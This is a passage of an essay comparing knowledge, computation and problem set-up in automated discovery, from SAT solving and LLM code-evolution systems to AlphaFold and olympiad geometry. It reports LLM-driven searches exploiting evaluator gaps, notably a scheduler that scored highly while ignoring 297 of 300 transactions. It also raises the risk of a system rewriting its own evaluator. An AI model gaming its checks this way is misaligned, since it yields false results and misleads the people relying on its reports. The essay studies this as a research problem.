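2. They simplified it. If a number belongs to only one triple, that triple can be ignored, because the number can always take whichever colour is needed. Repeating this left 3,745 numbers. Swapping red and blue changes nothing, so they also fixed the colour of 2,520, the number that occurs most often.
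3. A program split the problem into a million parts, each with a different set of colours for between 12 and 49 chosen numbers.
4. For each part, the same program made a further split, and a second program showed that every case led to a contradiction. After each dead end, the second program worked out which choices had caused it and added a constraint to avoid repeating them.
5. The programs recorded their reasoning in almost 200 terabytes of files, and a separate program checked every step.

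The search took about 35,000 processor hours, or about two days on 800 cores. Splitting took over 60% of that time. The splitting program tries a colour for a number and follows the consequences. For example, if 3 and 4 are red, 5 must be blue, and this may force the colours of other numbers. The program then splits on a number for which both colours would have strong consequences.

The program's speed depended heavily on how it measured these consequences. Heule and colleagues estimated from early trials that the job would take 300,000 processor hours with the default settings. Adjusting the settings by hand for this problem made the program almost nine times faster, a gain of about three bits. On one of five randomly chosen parts of the job, the adjusted version was six times as fast as the default, but on the other four it was only 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast.

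Using 800 cores instead of one cut the waiting time by a factor of up to 800, or 9.6 bits, and the default settings would still have finished on the same cluster in about 16 days. The gains from extra cores and from tuning the settings are both tiny compared with the gain from the general method. There are 2^3,744 possible colourings, a number with 1,128 digits, while 35,000 processor hours at a billion operations a second allow only about 2^57 operations. Even a simple program would not test every colouring, because it would abandon one as soon as all three numbers in a triple had the same colour. Still, no conceivable hardware could have replaced the solver's ability to rule out huge numbers of colourings at once.

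### What repeated sampling does

Language models offer a simpler way to use computation. A model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens and picks one at random, so asking the same question again can produce a different answer. If each try has probability p of being right, the chance that at least one of k tries is right is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With a success rate of one in a thousand, a thousand tries give a 63% chance of at least one right answer.

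Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how the share of problems solved at least once depends on the number of tries in *Large Language Monkeys*. The models they tested are old and weak by current standards, but the share clearly grew with more tries.

| Model | Problems | One try | Many tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | Faults in real software | 15.9% | 56% (250 tries) |
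| Gemma-2B | Programming contests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 tries) |
| Pythia-160M | Mathematics problems | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 tries) |

A weaker model, through repeated attempts alone, overtook the best system at the time, which fixed 43% of the software faults in a single try. The mathematics result is less impressive than it looks, because a problem counted as solved if the final answer was right, and a small model can sometimes guess a short answer without valid reasoning.

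For many models, each tenfold increase in tries added a similar number of percentage points to the share of problems solved. The chance of solving any single problem rises from low to high within about a hundredfold range of tries. The overall share rose more slowly and steadily because the problems varied in difficulty, with some solved in one try in ten and others in one in ten thousand.

Brown and colleagues also compared a model with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, with one of 70 billion. An answer from the larger model takes roughly nine times as much computation, so its better guidance is worthwhile only if it saves more than about three bits. With the same computation, the smaller model solved more problems on three sets of mathematics problems, but the larger one almost always did better on programming contests.

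### Adding feedback from the evaluator

Repeated sampling makes no use of failed attempts. *Evaluation-driven Scaling for Scientific Discovery* (Ye, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents SimpleTES, a system that shows the model scored earlier attempts and prompts it for a better one. The project's code, WILL's *SimpleTES*, divides the evaluation budget among separate lines of search, the steps in each line and the candidates at each step. With 1,000 evaluations, for example, it could run ten lines of 25 steps and keep the best of four candidates at each step. When choosing which earlier solutions to show the model, it favours those that led to good successors, with a bonus for those it has rarely used.

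SimpleTES produced record results on problems from six fields, using openly available models. It more than doubled the speed of LASSO, a widely used statistical algorithm, and cut the extra operations needed to run quantum circuits by 24.5%. It also consistently beat baselines that used stronger models. One general method worked across all six fields, which is good evidence for Sutton's view, but people still had to supply an evaluator, instructions and a starting program for each task.

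The way a system divides its computation also matters. In *Test-Time Scaling for Scientific Equation Discovery*, Lin, Lim and colleagues (2026) gave a model up to 128 attempts to find equations that fit data from biology and materials science. Combining simultaneous attempts with step-by-step improvement worked better than making all the attempts at once or improving a single candidate. The best number of attempts per round generally grew with the budget, while the finer details of the search made little difference.

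*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) used an even simpler rule and always asked the model to edit the best program found so far. One task was to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. In under five hours on eight graphics processors, the method beat every published result, including that of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's much more elaborate system. It also beat repeated sampling with the same number of model responses. But the margin over AlphaEvolve was less than 0.005%, and on a task about sets of whole numbers, the method had no significant advantage over repeated sampling.

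Removing the human-supplied starting program and hints made no difference to the circle result. But on Erdős's minimum-overlap problem, which concerns how much a function must overlap with its complement, removing the starting program gave the worst results of any version tested.

### Can the evaluator pick out the right answer?

More tries help only if there is a way to recognise a successful one. Brown and colleagues showed this with one model on a set of mathematics problems, where going from 100 tries to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when the system had to choose an answer itself, by majority vote or with another model as judge, the largest improvement was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

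Even a fairly accurate evaluator can accept more wrong answers than right ones when right answers are rare. Suppose one try in a thousand is right, and the evaluator accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 tries, it will accept about 10 right answers and 100 wrong ones. A million tries would give the same ratio.

In 1958, Hao Wang found it easier to program a machine to check whether a statement was true than to judge whether it was worth knowing. His second program generated and tested about 14,000 logical statements an hour and was supposed to keep only the interesting theorems. It kept about 1,000, but its rules for recognising trivial theorems were so crude that Wang called the result disappointing.

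Defenders of the computation view can reply that reliable evaluators exist for a large and growing range of problems. Proof checkers cover mathematics, and a computer can measure how fast a program runs. However, a result that scores well may not be what people want. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) points out that SimpleTES scores candidates with a programmed stand-in for the true objective. Beck and colleagues had to add checks to their evaluators after programs scored well by exploiting gaps in the rules. A larger search is more likely to find such gaps.

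### Answers the model almost never gives

The other main objection is that sampling cannot reach an answer to which the model gives almost no probability. Brown and colleagues found that eight models from the Pythia family solved none of the programming contest problems they were given, even with 10,000 tries each, and suspect that the models had been trained on too little code. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) similarly attributes the success of extra sampling to knowledge that the model already has but may not use in a single answer.

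If a proof takes forty steps and the model has an even chance of getting each one right, a complete attempt succeeds about once in a trillion tries. But if an evaluator can confirm each step separately, the model needs about two tries per step, or eighty in all. This explains why systems such as SimpleTES can get further than repeated sampling, though only if the evaluator gives credit for partial progress.

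Training can also make the right answer more probable. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) describes a system that keeps training a model on the problem it is trying to solve. It reports a record on the minimum-overlap problem, better than the result Beck and colleagues obtained with a smaller model and no training. But when Beck and colleagues tried a different training method, it raised the average score and lowered the best one. A discovery needs only one excellent candidate, so a model that gives reliably decent answers may be worse at finding it.

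Training during the search also takes a lot of computation. Song, Wang and Bu (2026), in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, replaced it with written lessons from earlier attempts, which the system adds to the model's input. This gave better results on all five of their mathematical tasks with about 83–85% less computation.

Ye and colleagues trained models on past successful runs of SimpleTES, so that the computation spent on earlier problems also helps with later ones. The trained models solved new problems on which the original models had failed.

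## The view that the set-up of the problem matters more than either

People prepared the problem for every program described so far. They decided what would count as a candidate and how to score it, and often added hints about where to look. According to the set-up view, people do much of the discovering when they make these decisions. The complaint that BACON was given its variables ready-made is an early version of this view.

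A good set-up is itself a form of knowledge, as Feigenbaum could reply, but the two views differ on what remains to be automated. A better search program can supply the decisive knowledge if that knowledge guides the search, but people still have to do the hardest part if it goes into choosing the problem, search space and evaluator.

A set-up can also leave the right answer out of the search space, in which case no search will find it, however well guided or fast.

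### Seven questions about autonomy

Coley, Eyke and Jensen (2020), in *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part I*, proposed seven questions for judging how far a machine made a discovery by itself:

1. How broadly do people define the goal?
2. How tightly do they restrict the search space?
3. How does the system choose its experiments?
4. How much better is its search than brute force?
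5. Who or what carries out the experiments?
6. How does the system organise and interpret the results?
7. Does the outcome add to broader scientific knowledge?

The debate between heuristics and speed is mostly about the fourth question, while the set-up view is about the first two. In *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part II* (2020), the same chemists applied the questions to 14 well-known projects and found that in most of them an expert had chosen a single number for the program to optimise. They added that researchers often gloss over how much manual work goes into setting the goal and narrowing the search space.

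One of the projects looked for molecules that block thrombin, an enzyme involved in blood clotting. By a common estimate, there are 10^60 possible small molecules. The chemists considered only the products of one reaction with four ingredients, which had 10, 10, 40 and 40 options. This left 160,000 molecules, a reduction of 182 bits. The program's search then needed a hundred to a thousand times fewer experiments than testing them all, a further reduction of seven to ten bits.

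The comparison exaggerates what the chemists contributed, since picking 160,000 molecules at random would have shrunk the space just as much. Their choice was valuable only to the extent that it made good molecules more common in the smaller set, and the size of that effect is unknown. Measuring the value of a set-up requires an experiment that changes the set-up and keeps the search the same.

### How FunSearch works

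FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, pairs a language model with an evaluator. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) applies it to the cap set problem. The points are lists of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2. Three points form a line if, in every position, their digits are all the same or all different. A cap set is a set of points that contains no line, and the aim is to find the largest one. When n is 2, there are nine points, and the largest cap set has four. When n is 8, there are 6,561 points, far too many to test every set.

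The researchers wrote most of the program themselves. Their skeleton starts with an empty set and keeps adding the point with the highest priority that does not complete a line. The language model writes only the function that assigns the priorities, in a loop with four steps:

1. The system picks two earlier versions of the function from its archive, favouring high scores and short code, and puts them in a prompt.
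2. The model writes a new version.
3. The evaluator runs it and counts the points in the resulting cap set. It discards versions that fail or take too long.
4. The new version goes into the archive with its score and may appear in later prompts.

The archive consists of separate populations called islands. Every four hours the system empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a good program from one of the remaining islands, so that one mediocre idea does not dominate the whole search.

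Much of the result comes from the skeleton. If every point has the same priority and the program takes the points in numerical order, it ends up with all the points that contain no 2. For eight digits this gives 2^8 = 256 points without any contribution from the model. The best function from FunSearch gives 512, more than any eight-digit cap set known before.

Only 4 of 140 runs found the set of 512. At that rate, ten runs would have had about a one in four chance of finding it. The discovery therefore depended on computation as well as a good skeleton.

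In a related result, people changed the search space partway through. The capacity measures how fast cap sets grow with the number of digits, and the best proven lower bound on it was 2.2180. FunSearch first raised the bound to 2.2184. The researchers then read the winning program and noticed that it treated certain groups of positions symmetrically. They restricted the search to sets with this symmetry, which made much larger cases manageable, and the bound rose to 2.2202. More than four-fifths of the total gain came after this change, but the idea for it came from a program that the search had found.

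### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, uses the same loop with fewer restrictions. It can rewrite whole files of several hundred lines, while FunSearch evolves a single function of up to about 20 lines. It also gives the model more information in each prompt and needs thousands of model responses, while FunSearch used millions.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on several. They usually had it write programs that search for a solution rather than programs that output one directly. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far. One slow, compute-intensive response from the model can therefore start a search that tests millions of candidates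 with little computation. This method relies on both heuristics, which the language model writes, and the raw speed of the processor.

People still provide a description of the problem, a starting program and usually the evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues needed at most a few hours per problem on average. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, describes many months of effort to discover the constraints and rewards that led the system to valid solutions. The difference is probably due to the kinds of problems involved. Many questions in mathematics come with an exact score, while experts in other fields may realize what they should have asked for only when they see a program that satisfies the wrong request.

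The choice of model mattered much more on some problems than on others. On an inequality that was quick to evaluate, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as one that cost 15 to 30 times as much per token, so the cheap model cost less overall. On a harder problem about Nikodym sets, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

### Twenty dollars for each method

If the set-up does most of the work, a very simple search should do nearly as well as an elaborate one on the same problem. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested this on nine mathematical bounds from the original AlphaEvolve work. They compared three methods:

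- Plain sampling is ordinary repeated sampling, which keeps the best program.
- Sequential sampling produces programs in rounds of 20. From the second round on, each prompt includes three programs picked at random from those that ran successfully in the previous round, whatever their scores.
- ShinkaEvolve is an openly available system similar to AlphaEvolve, with an archive, islands and dozens of settings.

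Each method could spend $20 per problem on models from Google's Gemini 2.5 family, and all used the same prompts, which contained very little expert advice. The table also includes results from AlphaEvolve, whose budget is unknown but probably much larger.

| Problem | Better if | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Plain sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
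| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
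| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Plain sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. The simple methods were also faster because they can run many attempts in parallel. They took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve.

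*CodeEvolve* (2025), which presents another evolutionary system, also reports that a better harness can help. A harness is the program around a language model that controls what the model sees, which attempts it builds on and how it uses the budget. With matched budgets, CodeEvolve beat ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve, on six of nine problems. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so luck could have changed several of these results.

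The kissing number, the number of equal spheres that can touch one central sphere, is the clearest exception to the pattern. AlphaEvolve raised the record in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593, but none of the 20-dollar searches found more than 438. Gideoni and colleagues note that models often write out such a solution directly instead of starting from known constructions, so a long chain of improvements probably helps on this problem.

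Plain sampling also did badly on machine learning competitions, where it matched or beat a specialised system called AIDE on only two of ten tasks, compared with six for sequential sampling. Programs for these tasks almost never ran on the first attempt, so Gideoni and colleagues had to let both simple methods read the error messages and repair the code.

### A better formulation of one inequality

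The same researchers then changed the set-up and kept the search methods fixed. They chose the uncertainty inequality, which concerns a function and its Fourier transform, the function that describes it as a mixture of waves. Under certain conditions, each of the two has a distance from zero beyond which it is never negative, and the product of these distances cannot fall below some constant. Any function that meets the conditions gives an upper limit for the constant, and the aim is to find the lowest limit.

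AlphaEvolve's version of the problem, which came from a 2017 mathematics paper, builds the function from four standard polynomials, so the search only has to choose how much of each to use. The 2017 paper had reached 0.3523, and AlphaEvolve and all three 20-dollar methods reached 0.3521.

Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight polynomials instead of four. They also rescaled the polynomials, because in the original form the largest of the eight would have a leading coefficient of 2^28, or about 268 million, and numbers of that size cause rounding errors. After these changes, all three methods reached 0.3482 for the same 20 dollars. The new formulation improved the bound about twenty times as much as searching within the old one had.

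This is good evidence for the set-up view, but it comes from only one problem. On three others, the group made the search space smaller, and every method then did worse. For example, when no circle could have a radius above 0.1, all three methods packed circles with radii adding up to 2.514, compared with about 2.636 without the limit. These tests confirm that all the methods can get close to the same maximum. They are weaker evidence for the value of a clever formulation, because excluding the best solutions is bound to lower the result.

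The symmetry in the cap set work helped by making the search space smaller, whereas the uncertainty inequality needed a larger one. A larger space can contain better answers, but they are harder to find. Choosing the right size takes some understanding of the problem.

### What expert hints are worth

ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes expert advice: the best known result, a suggestion to put larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges, and the name of a suitable software package. ShinkaEvolve reached its best published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three runs with a prompt that just described the task.

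Six runs are very few. If the hints had no effect and four of the six runs were going to succeed anyway, all three runs with hints would succeed one time in five. The stronger finding is that the same hints lowered the simple methods' scores, from 2.632 to 2.626 for plain sampling and from 2.636 to 2.621 for sequential sampling. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints to prevent that system's typical mistakes, which other methods may not make.

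Plain sampling did benefit from a different kind of help, a function in the prompt that computes the largest possible radii exactly for any given centres. With it, 1,000 samples were enough to match ShinkaEvolve's best packing, because the model only had to find good positions for the circles. So when a paper compares two systems that had different prompts, readers cannot tell whether the search or the prompt made the difference.

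### Thirty harnesses and no universal winner

Three other groups compared search methods on equal budgets without changing the problems. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, started with a simple rule that always edits the best program so far. They added the features of more elaborate systems one at a time, which gave 30 harnesses. They tested these with four models on three mathematical problems, using more than 3.1 million model calls.

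Each run had a budget of 1,600 calls with the two smallest models, 320 with a 20-billion-parameter model and 160 with a 120-billion-parameter model. No harness was reliably best across the 12 combinations of model and problem. Keeping a larger archive brought no significant gain by itself. Occasionally going back to an older program helped in some combinations and hurt in others. The full OpenEvolve design generally ranked below simpler ones.

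The choice of harness can still matter even though no harness is best for every problem. Different problems may suit different methods, as the no-free-lunch theorem would suggest. Gupta and colleagues also found that a run's early progress predicts its final score. They therefore started several harnesses, stopped those with weak early progress and gave the unused calls to the others. This worked better than committing to one harness picked at random.

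### Revising programs at 600,000 tokens

Methods that make the same number of calls can use very different amounts of computation, because a prompt full of old programs takes more computation than a short one. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, therefore limited each method to 600,000 tokens per problem, worth about four dollars, and counted every call toward that limit. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 40 programming-contest problems with no known perfect answer, such as planning a patrol route for a camera car. Each method could test its programs on five public cases, and hidden cases determined the final score.

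| Method | What it does | Programs tested per problem | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent refinement | revises a program for up to six turns, then starts afresh | 54 | 1,560 |
| FlashEvolve | revises, usually starting from the best program so far | 41 | 1,542 |
| Sequential refinement | revises in one long chain | 36 | 1,458 |
| Best-of-N | writes new programs and never revises them | 96 | 1,426 |
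| ShinkaEvolve | evolves programs from an archive | 27 | 1,402 |

Independent refinement beat best-of-N by 133 points although it tested little more than half as many programs. After each test, the model received the scores and error messages and could repair what had gone wrong. When Xu and colleagues removed the error messages and the results for individual cases, the model fully repaired 36% of partly failing programs on the next turn, down from 52%.

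ShinkaEvolve also showed the model earlier programs, but these filled almost half of each prompt and left enough tokens for only 27 tests. Even with twice the tokens, it still trailed FlashEvolve by 108 points, so prompt length was only part of the problem. Xu and colleagues had adapted ShinkaEvolve to their own token accounting, and its developers might have made it perform better. But the group recorded its predictions before each run, which makes it less likely that they picked a favourable comparison afterwards.

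### When the ranking depends on the budget

A comparison at one budget may give the wrong answer for another. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary systems on five tasks. Each system had 40 independent runs of 200 steps on each task, for a total budget of 8,000 candidate programs per task. On a task about the cost of sending data between cloud services, EvoX came last when each system had one run and first when each had 40. Most papers report one to three runs.

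In a follow-up, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026), the same group calculated how many tokens each proposal used. An evolutionary proposal took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, about six times as many as a program written from the task description alone. With equal numbers of tokens, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of system and task. It won by 23–28% in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, where the task is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. On that problem, editing a good arrangement keeps producing better ones. The comparison had to stop while evolution was still improving and sampling had nearly levelled off, so evolution's lead could grow with a larger token budget.

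The group also found an example of how much depends on the evaluator. One task was to schedule 300 database transactions, 100 in each of three sets, so that they finish as early as possible. The best program scored about five times as high as any that scheduled all 300, because it scheduled one transaction from each set and ignored the other 297, and the evaluator did not check that the schedule was complete. After the group corrected for this, the system's advantage over sampling fell from a factor of five to 2%. Only two of the system's forty runs had produced such a program.

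### How far the experiments support the view

Together, these studies are strong evidence that elaborate archives and islands add little on problems of this kind. They are weaker evidence for the set-up view, because the set-up might also add little. Only Gideoni and colleagues changed the formulation while keeping the search fixed, and only one of their changes helped.

The contest results count against the strongest form of the view. All the methods had the same problem statement, model and evaluator, yet their scores differed by more than 150 points. The winning methods used feedback to decide what to try next, a heuristic much like listening for clicks in Simon's safe. The evaluator made this possible by reporting errors in detail, so the winning methods' success depended on both the set-up and the heuristic.

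The budgets were also small, at four or twenty dollars per problem, so a method that starts slowly will look worse than it is. The models ranged from very small to capable but not leading, and a stronger model may make better use of an archive or not need one. The range of problems was narrow. Circle packing and the Heilbronn problem appear in three of the groups' tests, and nearly all the tasks have a numerical score that can improve gradually, whereas a proof is usually either right or wrong.

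### Can a system change its own formulation?

*Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies systems like OpenEvolve to research on computer performance. These systems automate designing and testing solutions. In a survey of over 30 researchers, those stages took about 40% of a project's time. People still choose the problem, build the evaluator and write up the results. Even if the automated stages took no time, a project would finish at most 1.7 times as fast.

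Language models already attempt one part of the set-up, turning a description in ordinary language into a formal problem. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) describes how often this goes wrong without any warning. On one set of planning problems with many interacting constraints, DeepSeek-V3.2's formulations ran successfully 91.1% of the time, but only 0.5% described the right problem. Claude Opus got 22.6% right, which rose to 31.1% with an added check that alters a constraint and tests whether the answer changes. Newer models may do much better, but this kind of error is hard to notice because the program still returns an answer.

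Inventing a new way to describe a problem is harder than translating one. In *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Yuan Cao and Haiqian Yang (2026) argue that AI systems face two obstacles here, a vocabulary gap and a verifier gap. The vocabulary gap is the difficulty of creating new concepts instead of recombining existing ones. In their account, a new concept is worthwhile if it shortens the solutions to a whole family of problems by more than it costs to define:

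cost of defining the concept + length of solutions with it < length of solutions without it

It must also make some problems feasible that were too hard before. If a new command takes 60 bits to define and shortens each of ten solutions by eight bits, it saves 20 bits overall, and under Levin search each of the ten searches becomes up to 256 times as fast.

Cao and Yang acknowledge that programs can already do this in a limited way. DreamCoder, for example, solves programming tasks, turns recurring pieces of code into new commands, and uses these on later tasks. But people supply both the tasks and the evaluator.

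The verifier gap is the difficulty of judging whether a new concept is worth keeping. Sometimes the test is clear but slow, as with a drug that needs years of trials. In other cases no current test can measure the concept's value, because the problems it will help with do not exist yet. Cao and Yang give the example of entropy, whose value became clear through later theories and technologies. They make a conceptual argument rather than run an experiment, so they identify an obstacle without showing how large it is.

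For many mathematical problems the verifier gap may hardly matter. In the uncertainty inequality, every function that meets the conditions gives a valid bound, whichever polynomials it is built from. A system could therefore propose new formulations and compare them using the same check. Some of the work people did for FunSearch also looks possible to automate. When AlphaEvolve found a general construction for a problem about finite fields, Georgiev and colleagues passed it to another AI system, Deep Think, which proved it correct and derived a formula for its size. A third system, AlphaProof, then put the proof into a computer-checkable form.

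Letting a system change the final check is riskier. The transaction scheduler got its false record from a gap that people had accidentally left in the evaluator, and a system free to rewrite its evaluator could create such gaps itself.

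## Whether a trained model counts as knowledge or as computation

Feigenbaum and Sutton disagree over where a search should get its guidance, and both sides can claim credit for a trained neural network. Like DENDRAL's rules, the network narrows a search by favouring some candidates over others. But no expert wrote its guidance. A computer produced it in advance by adjusting the network's parameters over many examples, and guidance obtained this way is called a learned prior.

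As the knowledge view holds, a program using a trained network relies on stored guidance to choose which candidates to try, and without that guidance the same hardware usually solves fewer problems. But the computation view is right that the guidance came from machine time spent on training instead of thousands of hours with experts. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) gives an example from chess, where a network can play strongly without searching because it learned from the values that an engine's search assigned to moves.

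### Two routes to a protein's shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of computing it instead. One is to simulate the physical forces between atoms, and the other is to look for patterns in the evolution of related proteins.

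D. E. Shaw Research built the Anton supercomputers for the physical route. A simulation works out the force on every atom, moves the atoms slightly and repeats. With steps of about two femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), one millisecond of motion takes 500 billion steps. The steps must run one after another, so Anton's specialised hardware speeds up each one. *Combined approaches from physics, statistics, and computer science* puts its performance at ten or more times that of conventional computers.

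In *How fast-folding proteins fold*, Lindorff-Larsen, Piana and colleagues (2011) used Anton to simulate 12 small proteins and the water around them for about eight milliseconds in total, or some four trillion steps. Eleven folded by themselves into the shapes known from experiments. The twelfth was unstable, so the group replaced it with a close relative, which folded.

Even Anton needs knowledge in the form of a force field, the set of formulas for the forces between atoms, and a faster machine does not correct errors in those formulas. *Systematic Validation of Protein Force Fields against Experimental Data* warns that a minor error can make the wrong shape the most stable one, because many proteins are only slightly more stable folded than unfolded.

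AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, takes mainly the evolutionary route. Its first author, John Jumper, had earlier worked on Anton and co-authored Shaw, Maragakis and colleagues (2010), *Atomic-Level Characterization of the Structural Dynamics of Proteins*. AlphaFold learned from a public archive with the structures of around 100,000 different proteins. For each new protein, it also receives the sequences of related ones. *Starting at Go* explains that these help because residues that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution, even if far apart along the chain. For example, if one residue becomes larger, the protein may keep working only if its neighbour becomes smaller. So pairs that change together are probably close in the folded protein.

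| | Anton (2011) | AlphaFold (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins | 12, with 10 to 80 residues | 87 protein domains in a blind test; one later prediction had 2,180 residues |
| Error | within 2 Å for 8 of the 12 | median of 0.96 Å; 2.8 Å for the next-best method |
| Training | none | about 11 days on 128 processor cores for one network |
| Computation per protein | 50 to 500 billion steps for each simulation | about a minute on one graphics processor for 384 residues, two hours for 2,500 |
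| Output | the whole folding process | the final shape, with a confidence estimate for each residue |

AlphaFold's typical error was smaller than the width of a carbon atom, about 1.4 ångströms (Å). The two error figures are not strictly comparable, because AlphaFold's figure excludes the worst 5% of residues while Anton's includes even the flexible ends of the chain. But the difference in the size and number of proteins is much too large for this to matter.

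AlphaFold's success depended on the network's design as well as on data. Jumper and colleagues designed parts of the network to compare residues in threes, because the distances between three points must obey the triangle inequality, meaning that no side of a triangle can be longer than the other two combined. They credit such built-in geometry and physics with helping the network learn from limited data. They also used computation to extend the data. A first version of AlphaFold predicted about 350,000 structures, and the group trained the final version on the most reliable of these as well as on the measured ones.

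Computation could not fully replace the evolutionary record. AlphaFold's accuracy falls substantially when a protein has fewer than about 30 related sequences, and having more than 100 adds little. Removing either of two large sequence collections lowered its score by less than one point out of 100, but removing both lowered it by 6.1 points.

Anton has the advantage on questions about how a protein folds. Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues used it to record more than 400 folding and unfolding events. In nine of the 11 proteins they compared, the different pathways were variations on a single route. An archive of finished structures contains little information about such pathways.

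The same division of labour broadly holds in 2026. Learned models are the standard way to predict a final shape, and since AlphaFold 3 in 2024 this includes the shapes of proteins bound to DNA or drug molecules. Simulation is still important for studying motion and timing. Researchers have also begun training networks on the output of simulations, which turns computation like Anton's into a learned prior too.

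### Thirty olympiad problems

The protein programs differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of training. Geometry allows a closer comparison, because researchers have tested many programs on the same 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected these problems in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* to test AlphaGeometry, another Google DeepMind system.

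Many geometry proofs need an auxiliary point, which is a point the problem does not mention. To prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, for example, we can add the midpoint of the third side. A line from there to the opposite corner splits the triangle into two identical halves. A deduction engine can derive everything that follows from a given figure, but it cannot add points by itself. It needs guidance on which points to add because there are infinitely many.

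In AlphaGeometry, a language model proposes a point whenever the deduction engine gets stuck, and the engine then tries again. The model learned to do this without any human proofs:

1. A program generated nearly a billion random figures.
2. The deduction engine derived new facts about each one.
3. For each fact, the program traced which parts of the figure the proof had used.
4. If the proof used a point that the fact itself did not depend on, that point became an example of a useful auxiliary point.

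This took 100,000 processors 72 hours and produced 100 million different theorems, nine million of them with auxiliary points.

The mathematician Wu Wen-tsün published a very different method in 1978, which turns geometry into algebra. For example, to prove that a triangle drawn in a semicircle has a right angle, we can place the ends of the diameter at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and the third corner at (x, y). The corner lies on the circle if x² + y² − 1 = 0. The angle there is right if (x + 1)(x − 1) + y² = 0. Multiplying out the second equation gives the first, so the theorem is true. In harder problems, Wu's method divides the polynomial for the conclusion by those for the assumptions and checks that the remainder is zero. It needs no auxiliary points, but the polynomials can become too large for the computer's memory.

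Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) returned to hand-written rules in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*. Their program, HAGeo, calculates the coordinates of everything in the figure and looks for coincidences, such as three lines that meet at one point or a midpoint that lies on a circle. It adds a few of these points, chosen at random, and reruns the deduction engine, up to 4,096 times per problem.

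*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) and *Euclid-Omni* (2026) describe two newer systems that use trained models. The table gives the scores of all these methods.

| Method | Source of guidance | Solved out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction engine alone | none | 14 or 15, depending on the version |
| Wu's method | algebra | 15 |
| Deduction with older hand-written rules | people | 18 |
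| Wu's method and deduction | algebra | 21 |
| Euclid-Omni | trained model | 22 |
| AlphaGeometry | trained model | 24 |
| HAGeo's engine with random points | none | 25 |
| HAGeo | people | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry2 | trained models | 30 |

Trinh and colleagues reported that AlphaGeometry solved 25 problems, but Duan and colleagues found that one of its proofs assumed without proof that three points lie on a line. Trinh and colleagues also reported that Wu's method solved only 10, with a limit of 48 hours per problem. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) translated the problems by hand and used the method to solve 15 on a laptop, 14 of them in under five seconds each. AlphaGeometry had failed to solve two of those 15. Extra computing time cannot explain the higher score, so the first comparison understated the strength of Wu's method.

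### What the scores say about training

HAGeo's result shows that a program can score very high on these problems without a neural network. It does not show that hand-written guidance is better than learned guidance, because HAGeo also has a much faster deduction engine, which took an average of 1.75 seconds per problem, compared with 42.77 seconds for AlphaGeometry's. Duan and colleagues did not try AlphaGeometry's language model with the faster engine. With random points, that engine already did about as well as AlphaGeometry, so much of HAGeo's lead may come from speed.

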